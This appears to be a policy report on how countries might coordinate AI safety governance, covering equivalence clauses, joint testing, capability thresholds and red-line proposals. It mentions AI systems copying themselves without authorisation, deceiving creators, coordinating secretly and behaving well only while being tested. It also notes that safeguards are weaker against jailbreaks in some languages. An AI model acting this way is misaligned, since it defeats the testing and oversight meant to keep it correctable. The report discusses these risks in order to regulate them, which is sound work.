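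A smaller country could ask for evidence that a developer has already prepared for a larger buyer or for the EU. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that the documents required by the AI Act make safety claims easier to check across borders. Handing over an existing file costs a developer very little, so even a modest contract might justify it. A test in Swahili would cost more, and a developer might prefer to lose a small contract than pay for one. Purchasing conditions also apply only to what the government buys, and a ministry with no good alternative may waive them.

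A financial supervisor can tell the banks it licenses to obtain evidence about any AI model they use, so it needs no power over the developer. Schwab and colleagues counted 55 provisions in soft law that an authority could enforce, and 15 of them came from four financial documents. None of the financial documents in the study is a statute, so authorities can issue them quickly but can also withdraw them easily.

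A developer that refuses to cooperate can stay in the country but may lose the country's banks as customers, because the bank supervisor can order them to stop using its model. This threat is credible if banks can switch to another model. It is much weaker if every bank depends on the same two developers, because ordering all the banks to stop could disrupt the financial system that the supervisor is supposed to protect.

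Control of chip-making inputs is potentially the most powerful means of influence and the most dangerous to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory used with them. These countries could in principle refuse to supply a developer that ignored their safety demands. The developer could not respond by leaving their markets, because it needs their products.

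Leicht agrees that this power is real but calls its use "economically suicidal". The countries would lose some of their most valuable exports, and the United States could retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American components and Taiwan relies on American military support. Data centres that already have their chips would keep running, so the pressure would take time to build. A quiet threat might help a country negotiate access to a model, but few governments would risk so much to secure a better safety test. Leicht nevertheless warns that these countries might try to halt AI development if it hurt their economies badly enough.

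Joint purchasing could give small countries some of the bargaining power of a large one. Suppose ten countries each bring a developer $8 million in annual profit, and they want safety tests in their own languages that would cost $30 million a year. The developer would refuse if one country made the tests a condition of buying, but it would probably accept if all ten did, because together they bring in $80 million in profit.

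The group would be hard to keep together, because the developer could offer one government a discount or a data centre if it dropped the condition. Lancieri and colleagues describe a similar process in the EU, where technology companies encouraged Ireland to keep taxes and regulation light by bringing it jobs and exports. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered comparable incentives. A joint contract with penalties for leaving would help, but the African Union and ASEAN would first need their members to agree on what to buy.

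**Sharing incident data with the AI Office** would let other countries benefit from the EU's powers. Iradukunda suggests that a government keep a database of serious incidents, classified by the categories of harm in the EU's Code, and pass the records to the AI Office. If Kenya reported that a model had repeatedly helped criminals attack hospitals, the office could ask the developer for information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order changes. Kenya could also alert the panel of independent scientists that advises the office, or raise the matter in the international network of AI institutes, of which Kenya is a member.

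Reporting incidents to the AI Office is the cheapest option for a poor country, and a developer would gain little by leaving Kenya because the reports would concern a model it still sells in Europe. But Kenya has not yet set up the reporting channel that its strategy promises. The AI Office would decide which cases to pursue, and Iradukunda acknowledges that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda and the methods. With 36 people in its evaluation unit, the office might well put European incidents first. Even a successful case would help Kenya only if the developer changed the model itself, because a new filter only for European users would not protect Kenyan hospitals.

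## How can different legal regimes be made to work together?

A Kenyan record of an AI incident would help the EU's AI Office only if it contained the details the office needs. Governments have several ways to make reports, tests and compliance work from one regime usable in another. The table orders these methods roughly by how much control a government gives up over its own rules.

| Method | What governments have to do | Use for advanced AI |
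|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Match the requirements of two frameworks | Singapore and the United States, for voluntary frameworks |
| Shared reporting form | Agree on the questions | OECD forms for developers' practices and for incidents |
| Joint testing | Agree on a method and compare results | International Network of AI institutes |
| Common technical standard | Rely on requirements that another body wrote | ISO/IEC 42001, with European standards delayed |
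| Equivalence clause | Accept compliance with another regime's rule | California, New York and Illinois, for federal rules only |
| Mutual recognition | Accept each other's tests, certificates or compliance | No known agreement on frontier models |

### Crosswalks and shared forms

A crosswalk is a table that sets the requirements of one framework beside the closest matches in another. A company that has documented its testing for one framework can see what it can reuse for the other and what is missing. No regulator has to change a rule or accept anyone else's judgement. Singapore, for example, has mapped AI Verify onto the American risk management framework, but both frameworks are voluntary. In October 2025 Faveri and colleagues noted that there was no official crosswalk for legal requirements across American states and other countries.

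Matching entries in a crosswalk can also hide differences. Even "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions, as Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a United Nations University report funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime. A crosswalk would probably match "serious incident" in EU law with "critical safety incident" in Californian law, but a chatbot's fatal dosing error would probably count only in the EU.

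Governments that share a reporting form agree on the questions but not on what counts as a good answer. The OECD's form for the Hiroshima code has seven parts, which cover topics such as how a developer identifies risks, protects its models and labels AI-generated content. Twenty organisations reported in the first round in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC. Meta did not report, nor did any Chinese developer, and few organisations have joined since. Companies answer in their own words, so a regulator in Peru can learn that two developers test their models for hacking skills but cannot easily compare the results.

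The OECD published a framework for incident reports in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include what happened, what harm followed and which AI system was involved. Only seven are mandatory, so a government with few staff could start with a short form.

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the state's incident report form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. An analyst could copy the date and description into the OECD's format, but the report might not include the number of people hurt or the country where the incident happened. California would have to collect more information for its records to be of much use to other governments.

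### Joint testing

Joint testing takes more staff and money but still requires no change in the law. Several government institutes test the same model and try to explain any differences in their results. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, a tendency to invent facts, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

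Members of the International Network, led by Singapore, published the results of a larger exercise in June 2025. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. They translated thousands of prompts and looked for five kinds of failure, such as leaking private information or helping with violent crime. Safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The institutes also had an AI model grade the answers. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' often enough that the institutes advised keeping people involved.

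A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyberattacks. Results depended on settings such as how many attempts an agent had and how much text it could generate. The testers also had to read the agents' step-by-step records, because a failure could reflect a technical fault rather than a lack of skill.

For interoperability, the findings about method matter more than the scores. If two institutes can get different results from the same model, a regulator in Seoul cannot safely rely on a European test report unless it knows the test settings. CEIMIA's *Policy Brief*, which summarises the longer report by Faveri and colleagues, cites the NanoDefine project as a precedent. The project's researchers validated common methods for measuring nanomaterials, which gave EU regulators and manufacturers a shared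 basis for classifying them. A model's ability to hack is harder to measure than a particle's size, because it can change with the prompt and the tools the model has.

### Technical standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires them to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and correct problems. Independent certifiers can check compliance, and Anthropic is among the certified companies. But the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so two certified developers could accept very different risks of misuse. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their risk frameworks, but does not require them to follow any particular standard.

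The EU wanted standards that fitted its own law more closely. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their draft on quality management went out for public consultation only in October 2025. They wrote a new text because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act aims to protect other people's health, safety and rights. The delayed standards concern high-risk systems, so even when finished they would not cover how to evaluate a frontier model, which the Code of Practice does for now.

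International standards also change slowly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that committees typically revise them every five years. On that schedule, ISO/IEC 42001 would come up for revision around the end of 2028.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Position* that AI governance needs common technical protocols like ISO's as well as laws. A law would define acceptable behaviour, and a protocol would specify how to demonstrate it. They propose a "nutrition label" for AI, a structured file that software can read and compare. It would report the system's energy use, where its training data came from, and at least two measures of fairness. A regulator in any country could then apply its own limits to the same file.

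Cybersecurity offers two precedents. ISO 27001, a standard for information security, helped companies put the EU's data protection law into practice. The software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, spread after the US government began to require it from suppliers. The software bill of materials is the more useful precedent because it shows how a large buyer can establish a format without a treaty.

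Wasi and colleagues concede that the comparison with ISO 27001 has limits. That standard governs how a company works, while an AI label has to describe how a model behaves, and a model may respond to a new prompt in ways that nobody tested at certification. Their label would also let developers choose the fairness measures that make their models look best, because researchers define fairness in several incompatible ways. The proposal requires developers to disclose their choice, but labels based on different measures would still not be comparable. The three core subjects also leave out loss of control and help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are the main concerns of the rules for frontier models. A label could cover these risks only after governments had agreed on tests for them.

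### Equivalence clauses in three American states

An equivalence clause lets a company meet one regime's duty by complying with another regime's rule. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each contain one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share a template that has effectively become a national standard, although they differ in details such as audits.

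Morrison Foerster explains that all three clauses work the same way. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the state's conditions. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard. As long as the developer follows it, the state treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
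|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Office of Emergency Services | The state office that receives incident reports | The state's emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general |
| Power to designate | May | May | Must, if a federal standard meets the conditions |
| Duties a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk framework and audits |
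| State deadline for comparison | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours in the version the Senate passed |
| Copy of the federal report to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |
| If the standard no longer qualifies | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must issue updated guidance |

In California and New York, the federal rules on incident reporting must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an article on the law's reporting rules, sets out nearly the same test as California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also requires the federal standard to address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state law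 and to mandate independent audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's.

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical incidents to a federal agency within ten days but did not require audits. California could accept the federal rule in place of its own, because its deadline is fifteen days. New York probably could not, because its deadline is 72 hours. If Congress shortened the federal deadline to 72 hours, New York could accept the rule, but Illinois still could not, because a federal law must meet all of Illinois's conditions, including audits, to replace even the state's reporting duty. If Congress also required audits, a developer could send one report to the federal agency and a copy to New York, and would owe California and Illinois no separate report.

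None of the three states appears to have designated a federal standard yet, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive law that they could use. The voluntary federal framework of June 2026 is a poor candidate. It concerns access to models before release, and parts of it are classified, so a state would struggle to show that it was equivalent to the state's own standard.

### What happens if the federal standard weakens

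Suppose all three states accepted the 72-hour federal rule and the federal government then extended the deadline to 30 days. California and New York would have to revoke their designations before their own deadlines applied again. Until then, a developer that met the 30-day deadline would still count as complying. Revoking a regulation takes time, so reports could arrive late for months.

The Illinois clause is less clear. It requires the agency to issue updated guidance, but it treats a developer as compliant until the developer itself withdraws its declaration. Removing the federal rule from the agency's list would probably end the arrangement, because the clause covers only a "designated" standard. A developer could still dispute that, and the legislature could have avoided the problem by copying California's wording.

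A federal standard would not clearly lose its designation if the responsible agency stopped acting on reports, because the tests in California and New York depend on what the federal document requires and is intended to do. The states have some protection, because breaking a designated federal standard also violates state law. California's attorney general could therefore sue a large developer that ignored the standard, even if the federal government did nothing. This also gives legal force to federal guidance that would otherwise be voluntary, although a developer can avoid the risk by following the state rules instead.

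Congress could make all three clauses irrelevant by overriding (preempting) the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal from the House. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Morrison Foerster suggests that the equivalence clauses reduce the risk that courts will find the state laws preempted when Congress has not addressed the question. The clauses would not protect the state laws if Congress expressly overrode them.

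### What two countries would have to change

The three clauses recognise only federal documents, so the most obvious change would be to let an agency designate a foreign one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, shows how a legislature might do this. It would protect a developer from liability for certain catastrophic harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that had produced a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

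The bill is a poor model in other respects. It does not assign an agency to compare the EU's requirements with Illinois's, and it has no procedure for withdrawing recognition if the EU weakens them. A developer would only have to agree to be bound, and it might later break the agreement. Any mistake would fall on the people harmed, because they would lose the right to sue.

A sounder arrangement between, say, South Korea and the EU would need several things that American states can partly take for granted. The two regimes would have to cover similar events, or each would have to keep a separate reporting duty for events the other left out. Each regulator would need to see the reports, which New York ensures by requiring copies, and would need permission to share confidential ones. California's SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to state bodies and the federal government but does not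 mention foreign regulators. New York's law lets its office send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign regulators.

Enforcement would be harder still. If breaking the EU rule also broke Korean law, a Korean court might have to decide what the AI Act means by "without undue delay", which is a question for the EU's Court of Justice. Each government would also have to warn the other before changing its rules. The EU amended its AI Act only two years after it took effect, so these warnings would be needed often.

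European data protection law shows that one jurisdiction can accept another's rules as equivalent to its own, but that a court can overturn the decision. The European Commission can decide that another country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard, which lets companies send data there without extra safeguards. It has done so for Japan and South Korea, among others. But the Court of Justice struck down two such decisions for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance powers, and companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers at short notice.

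Mutual recognition requires this kind of trust in both directions. Governments usually start by accepting each other's test results rather than whole laws. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, approved American laboratories can certify telecommunications equipment against EU rules, and European ones can do the same for American rules. The AI Act allows similar agreements for bodies that assess high-risk systems, but has no equivalent for evaluations of general-purpose models. CEIMIA recommends agreements that would make AI audits valid across borders. The audits Illinois requires could provide useful evidence under such agreements, but they mainly check whether a developer has followed the law and its own risk framework, so a foreign regulator would still have to judge whether that framework was strict enough.

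### Do common standards entrench the countries that write them?

If the EU, the United States and a few rich allies agree to accept one another's standards, everyone else may have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that established companies can capture technical standards, and that the cost of compliance can exclude firms in the Global South. But CEIMIA repeats the common warning that fragmentation favours large companies. Both claims can be true, because the effect depends on which rules a firm faced before.

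Common standards tend to favour exporters over firms that sell only at home. Suppose two Kenyan start-ups each earn $400,000 a year, and getting and keeping an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate costs $40,000 a year. One sells a triage assistant only in Kenya, where no binding AI law applies. If hospitals start to demand the certificate, the start-up will spend a tenth of its revenue on it. The other exports to the EU and South Korea and would otherwise pay $30,000 for separate paperwork in each. If both jurisdictions accepted the certificate instead, it would save $20,000. The American equivalence clauses hardly affect either start-up, since neither trains frontier models.

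Common standards can also determine which risks regulators look for. A developer may produce only the test report that EU and US regulators both accept, and that report may not cover fraud in Swahili. The International Network's tests in ten languages show that participation can change what institutes measure, although the tests do not bind any developer.

Wasi and colleagues propose open standards with low-cost ways of applying them, including working examples that small firms can copy. ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards because they rely on the income. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. However, a start-up with free access to a standard still has to pay for an audit, which costs more than the standard.

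Faveri and colleagues call for funding to broaden participation in standards bodies. CEIMIA's account of the EU's INSPIRE Directive, which required member states to publish environmental maps and data in common formats, suggests that such help is useful but limited. The EU supported states with fewer resources, and governments gained better access to one another's data, but implementation remained uneven. The states that received support also had a vote on the directive itself, whereas paying for Kenyan delegates to travel to a standards committee would not give Kenya a vote on EU or American law.

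A minimum level of protection would address the content of the rules more directly. The American clauses already include one in the phrase "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than", since a state need not accept a federal rule that is clearly weaker than its own. Kenya could likewise accept a developer's EU safety report but still require a test in Swahili, if it had the bargaining power to insist. A country with no rules of its own would first have to enact at least a short list of requirements to compare foreign standards with.

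## What would agreement on governed capabilities require?

A country that wants to compare a foreign safety standard with its own has to know which abilities each standard rules out, but few laws specify any. A governed capability is something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a weapon, that a rule names as the trigger or object of a duty. Two regimes can use each other's test results on such a capability only if they agree on what to measure. To reach the same decision about a model, they must also agree on the level at which the capability becomes unacceptable.

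### Rules on capabilities, uses and outcomes

Schwab and colleagues classify prohibitions by their target. A capability prohibition concerns what a system can do, regardless of how people use it. A use prohibition concerns a particular application, and an outcome prohibition concerns a harmful result, regardless of intent.

A government worried about fraud with cloned voices could forbid companies to release a model that can imitate a stranger from a short recording. It could instead forbid people to use a cloned voice to deceive a bank, or make companies liable for the losses that cloned voices cause.

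Testing before release can enforce only the first of these rules. Testers can give the model a hundred recordings and count how many imitations fool listeners. At that stage nobody has used the model to deceive a bank or cause a loss, so the government can enforce the other rules only later, through investigations, incident reports and lawsuits. It could require filters against fraud before release, but checking whether they work is also a test of what the system can do. The delay matters most for harm that nobody can undo, such as an epidemic, and less for fraud, where a bank can refund the customer.

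### The parts of an agreement

An enforceable agreement on a capability needs six parts: a named capability, a threshold, a test, a tester with access to the model, a body that receives the result, and a consequence. Nobody has to act on a test result if the agreement sets no threshold. Outside testers need access because otherwise each developer decides for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold.

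For help with biological and chemical weapons, existing arrangements supply some of these parts.

| Part | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named capability | In the Code of Practice | In the AI Security Institute's tests | In the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Threshold | Each developer sets its own | None in law | Each developer sets its own |
| Test | State-of-the-art evaluation, with detail in the Code | The institute's own methods | The developer's choice |
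| Tester with access | The developer, and the AI Office if it demands access | The institute, if the developer agrees | The developer |
| Body that receives the result | AI Office | The institute and the developer | The public, through published summaries |
| Consequence | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | None in law | Up to $1 million per violation |

The EU comes closest to having all six, but none of the three has a public threshold that applies to every developer. Under the EU's Code, two companies could therefore get the same test result and treat it differently.

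### A worked case: uplift towards biological or chemical weapons

Testers can measure uplift, or how much a model adds to a person's own abilities, much as medical researchers measure the effect of a drug. They recruit people with similar training, divide them at random into two groups, and give both groups the same task, time limit and ordinary sources, such as the internet. Only one group gets the model. The task is a harmless stand-in that requires similar skills to the dangerous one. Graders who do not know which group a person was in then decide who succeeded.

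The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on expert discussions held in London, describes a version of this method that also measures how well the AI does alone. It recommends such studies for testing whether a model can manipulate people, but the same design works for testing weapons-related capabilities.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10 succeed without the model and 25 with it.

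Uplift = 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points

Country A and Country B have identically worded laws: no company may release a model that gives a novice "significant uplift" towards a biological or chemical weapon. Country A's guidance defines "significant" as an increase of at least 10 percentage points in the novice's success rate, and Country B's as at least 20. If a test finds that a model raises the success rate by at least 10 points but less than 20, Country A bans the model and Country B allows it. Accepting each other's test reports would not resolve this, because the two countries already agree on the test result. The outcome also depends on the choice of measure. If the same increase multiplied the success rate by 2.5, Country B would have banned the model had its guidance defined "significant" as a doubling.

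Even a shared threshold can produce opposite verdicts, because a small study gives an uncertain answer. The usual 95% margin of error here is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

The true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. Suppose both countries set the threshold at 10, but Country A makes the developer prove that its model is below the threshold, while Country B makes the regulator prove that the model is above it. Neither can be proved with a range this wide, so Country A would ban the model and Country B would allow it. With 1,000 people in each group, the range would narrow to about 12 to 18 points and both countries would ban the model, but a trial of that size would be slow and expensive. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international meetings of scientists, puts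 the burden of proof on developers.

The countries would also have to agree on which AI models, if any, the comparison group may use. Suppose 10% of people succeed without any AI, and four successive models raise that to 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%. Users of the second model gain 12 points over people who have no AI, which is above a 10-point threshold. But each model adds only 6 points over the one before it, so a regulator who compared each model with its predecessor would allow all four, even though together they more than tripled the success rate. One argument for comparing with the previous model is that banning a new model prevents little harm if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

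Finally, testers have to decide whether to switch off the developer's filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model but could give different results. For an open-weight model, the unfiltered result is more relevant because users can leave the filters out.

### What national law offers as a starting point

Negotiators could not take a capability threshold from the existing national prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted, because none of the 127 takes effect at a set level of capability. Ninety of them address uses, 24 address capabilities and 13 address outcomes.

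The capability prohibitions are also less often legally binding than the use prohibitions, at a fifth compared with about half. Nineteen of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the UAE, Australia and India.

Detection is a further weakness. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Most of the others rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14% of them identify someone else, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore. Absolute bans do worse than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 specifying no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or concern for reputation. Conditional bans usually belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

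The split between absolute and conditional bans would also make a common text harder to adopt. The national bans in Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore are all absolute, while 90% of the EU's are conditional. A treaty written in one form would need redrafting to fit countries that use the other.

Only one of the prohibitions concerns mass-casualty weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. The study excluded defence and national security law, where governments may have relevant rules that they do not publish, and general criminal law that does not mention AI. Making a nerve agent or hacking a power station is a crime in most countries, whether or not a chatbot helps. The figures therefore show that hardly any civilian law limits the help a model can give, but not that governments tolerate the harm.

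### Four wordings for loss of control

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. Schwab and colleagues found four ways of regulating it, no two of which share a threshold or trigger. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to an invented case in which an AI agent copies itself to a second server during a test without harming or deceiving anyone.

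| Source | Rule | The agent that copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics documents in the UAE | AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans | Probably no breach |
| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework | Limits on self-replication, and a switch that stops the system in real time | Breach |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | A human must approve critical actions | Breach only if copying counts as critical and nobody approved it |
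| EU Code of Practice | The developer must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Depends on the level of risk the developer said it would accept |

The Australian version is probably the most useful to negotiators, because a tester can check it by telling the system to stop and seeing whether it does. The framework also covers whether a system shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. But it is mandatory only for the state's own agencies, so it does not bind developers.

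A model that stops on command in such a test may not always do so, a problem that mostly doesn't affect tests for voice cloning. According to The Future Society, experts at the London discussions warned that a model might behave well during testing and pursue other goals afterwards.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A red line is a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour judged too dangerous to ever permit. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed red lines against systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

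The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as have over 90 organisations, including the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign.

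The campaign gives examples but leaves the exact lines to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and others concern behaviours, such as a system that replicates itself without authorisation.

The cyber example shows how hard it is to draw such a line. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos to find software flaws for repair, and a ban on models with that ability would have stopped them too. The campaign therefore proposes to prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, which would still allow restricted access. One version of the line covers agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them. That is close to a threshold, but it would move whenever defenders became faster or slower.

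By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement. The campaign's plan was more modest than its headline demand: a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would open the way to negotiations by the end of the year. The campaign has gained some official support. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In November several developers signed France's Paris Call, which promises shutdown mechanisms but which CeSIA said lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

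A year after the launch, the organisers' *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) made a more specific demand, urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make AI systems more capable. A threshold for this is especially hard to choose. Participants in the London discussions noted that developers already use AI to train and improve AI, so any limit would have to fall at a somewhat arbitrary point in a continuous process.

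### The Athens Roundtable's domains

At the Athens Roundtable on AI and the rule of law, held in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in a closed session to consider which risks nobody should permit. The Future Society groups their answers into seven domains and cautions that the proposed limits do not represent full consensus.

| Domain | One line that participants discussed | Target |
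|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No public release of systems able to shift beliefs on a scale that threatens users' autonomy | Capability |
| Loss of control | No models able to coordinate secretly with other AI systems | Capability |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | No answers that help malicious actors develop such weapons | Capability |
| Offensive cyber capability | Strict limits on giving outside models access to sensitive data | Use |
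| Control of critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without a human | Use |
| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | No attacks on people without meaningful human control | Use |
| Human rights and justice | No criminal sentences decided by AI | Use |

Participants named automated hacking as an unacceptable risk, but the cyber lines they discussed concern covert communication and access to data. None limits how good a model may be at hacking, and none has a numerical threshold. The table therefore shows agreement on subjects more than on rules.

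The *Global Call* site reports that the same six domains emerged independently at each of six workshops, including the one in London. The six are the first four in the table, with children's safety and manipulation counted separately, plus autonomous weapons. The result is encouraging, but because the campaign convened the workshops, it is weaker evidence of convergence than the same result from six unconnected groups would be. The shared list also leaves out human rights and justice, so Schwab and colleagues found no place in it for eight of the EU's binding prohibitions, including those on scraping facial images and on inferring people's political opinions from biometric data. The EU has the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in their study.

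Schwab and colleagues have ties to this campaign. One of the five works for The Future Society, and they thank two of the campaign's lead organisers for help with the paper. Even so, their main conclusion, that national law could not supply most of the material for an agreement on red lines, is unwelcome to the campaign.

### Should verification come first?

Schwab and colleagues suggest that, for countries without a frontier developer, working out what anyone can verify may be more urgent than deciding what to prohibit. If a government's institute can only advise, the government could give it access to models, or attach a consequence to its results, without waiting for a treaty.

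Dubai's financial free zone has done something similar. Its 2023 data protection rules allowed some commercial uses of AI only under certain conditions, but included no way to check compliance. In 2026 the zone created a certification scheme to do this.

A regulator cannot block a model because of a test result until someone decides which results are unacceptable. Schwab and colleagues partly concede this when they argue that tighter definitions, including of the capabilities to prohibit, would do more for convergence than any single further instrument. The two positions are compatible if governments start with the parts that need no threshold. They could require developers to allow outside tests and report the results, then use those results to choose a threshold. But testing could continue for years without anyone choosing a threshold, as it has in Britain.

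Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, already test some frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements. Schwab and colleagues cite reports from evaluators that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. METR also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control, which shows that a government can buy expertise it lacks. But none of the laws in the study requires a developer to admit outside testers.

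The London participants strongly agreed that independent testing before release should be mandatory. Under one proposal, governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license private organisations to check models against them. A developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. The proposal is based on UL Solutions, which certifies the safety of products. The comparison is useful, but AI models are harder to test than electrical plugs because they may behave differently when inspected and the methods for testing them are less well established. If developers chose and paid their testers, the testers would also have a reason to be lenient.

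### Is compute a workable substitute?

Training compute avoids many of these problems. A developer knows the figure before release, measuring it requires no volunteers, and the number is the same in every language. Researchers are developing cryptographic and hardware-based methods that would let an inspector verify how much compute a company used without seeing the model's parameters. The EU and South Korea already use compute thresholds, though theirs differ by a factor of ten.

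However, as the London participants warned, a fixed threshold becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that the compute needed for a given level of biological uplift falls by two-thirds each year. If a model with that level of uplift needed 10^26 operations in 2026, an equally dangerous model would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029. The 2029 model would fall below both the Korean and the EU thresholds.

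Compute is therefore better suited to deciding which models need testing than to deciding which ones a company may release.

### Are company frameworks already converging?

At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The *Global Call* site points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since put some red lines into practice through their own safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

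If the frameworks are converging, governments could adopt what the companies have in common. Some of the London participants wanted regulators to start by measuring whether companies keep their existing commitments. That would be quick, and companies would find it hard to call their own rules unworkable.

The evidence for convergence is stronger on which capabilities to cover than on where to set the thresholds. The campaign acknowledges that the companies' definitions of critical capabilities would need to be harmonised and strengthened. Two frameworks that both cover "critical" cyber capability could differ as much as Country A and Country B do on "significant" uplift. A company can also rewrite its framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient. California's law holds large developers to their published frameworks but lets them set the thresholds.

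### What states without developers could contribute

Some parts of an agreement depend on knowledge that developer states do not have. Uplift depends on what people can already do, so a result from American graduates may not hold for people with different training or sources. Manipulation depends even more on local conditions. A test of whether a model can shift Kenyan voters' beliefs needs Kenyan participants and researchers who understand the country's politics. The joint tests in ten languages have shown that safeguards vary by language.

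These states could also supply evidence from incidents. The Future Society argues that patterns of incidents and near misses can reveal where a new line is needed. A country that records how criminals misuse models could therefore influence which capabilities others test.

States without a frontier developer already have a formal say on weapons, because they belong to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions and can vote on how to apply them. Several London participants would rather extend these conventions to AI, through court rulings and interpretation, than negotiate a new and possibly weaker treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies compliance with the chemical convention, began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026, but the biological convention has no comparable inspectorate. Both treaties prohibit weapons rather than models that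 could help someone make them, so lawyers would have to argue that releasing such a model is a breach.

National purchasing rules may be quicker. The London participants broadly agreed that governments should advance red lines through procurement, financing and sectoral rules, and should draft model laws that countries can adapt. With a common draft, ten small countries could ask a developer for the same uplift test instead of ten different ones.

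### Why secrecy could exclude them again

Tests for dangerous capabilities have to be partly secret. A detailed test for biological uplift could give useful information to people who want to cause harm, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Companies may also claim that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, which The Future Society describes as a barrier to challenging decisions made with AI. The US government already uses a classified threshold to decide which models it examines before release.

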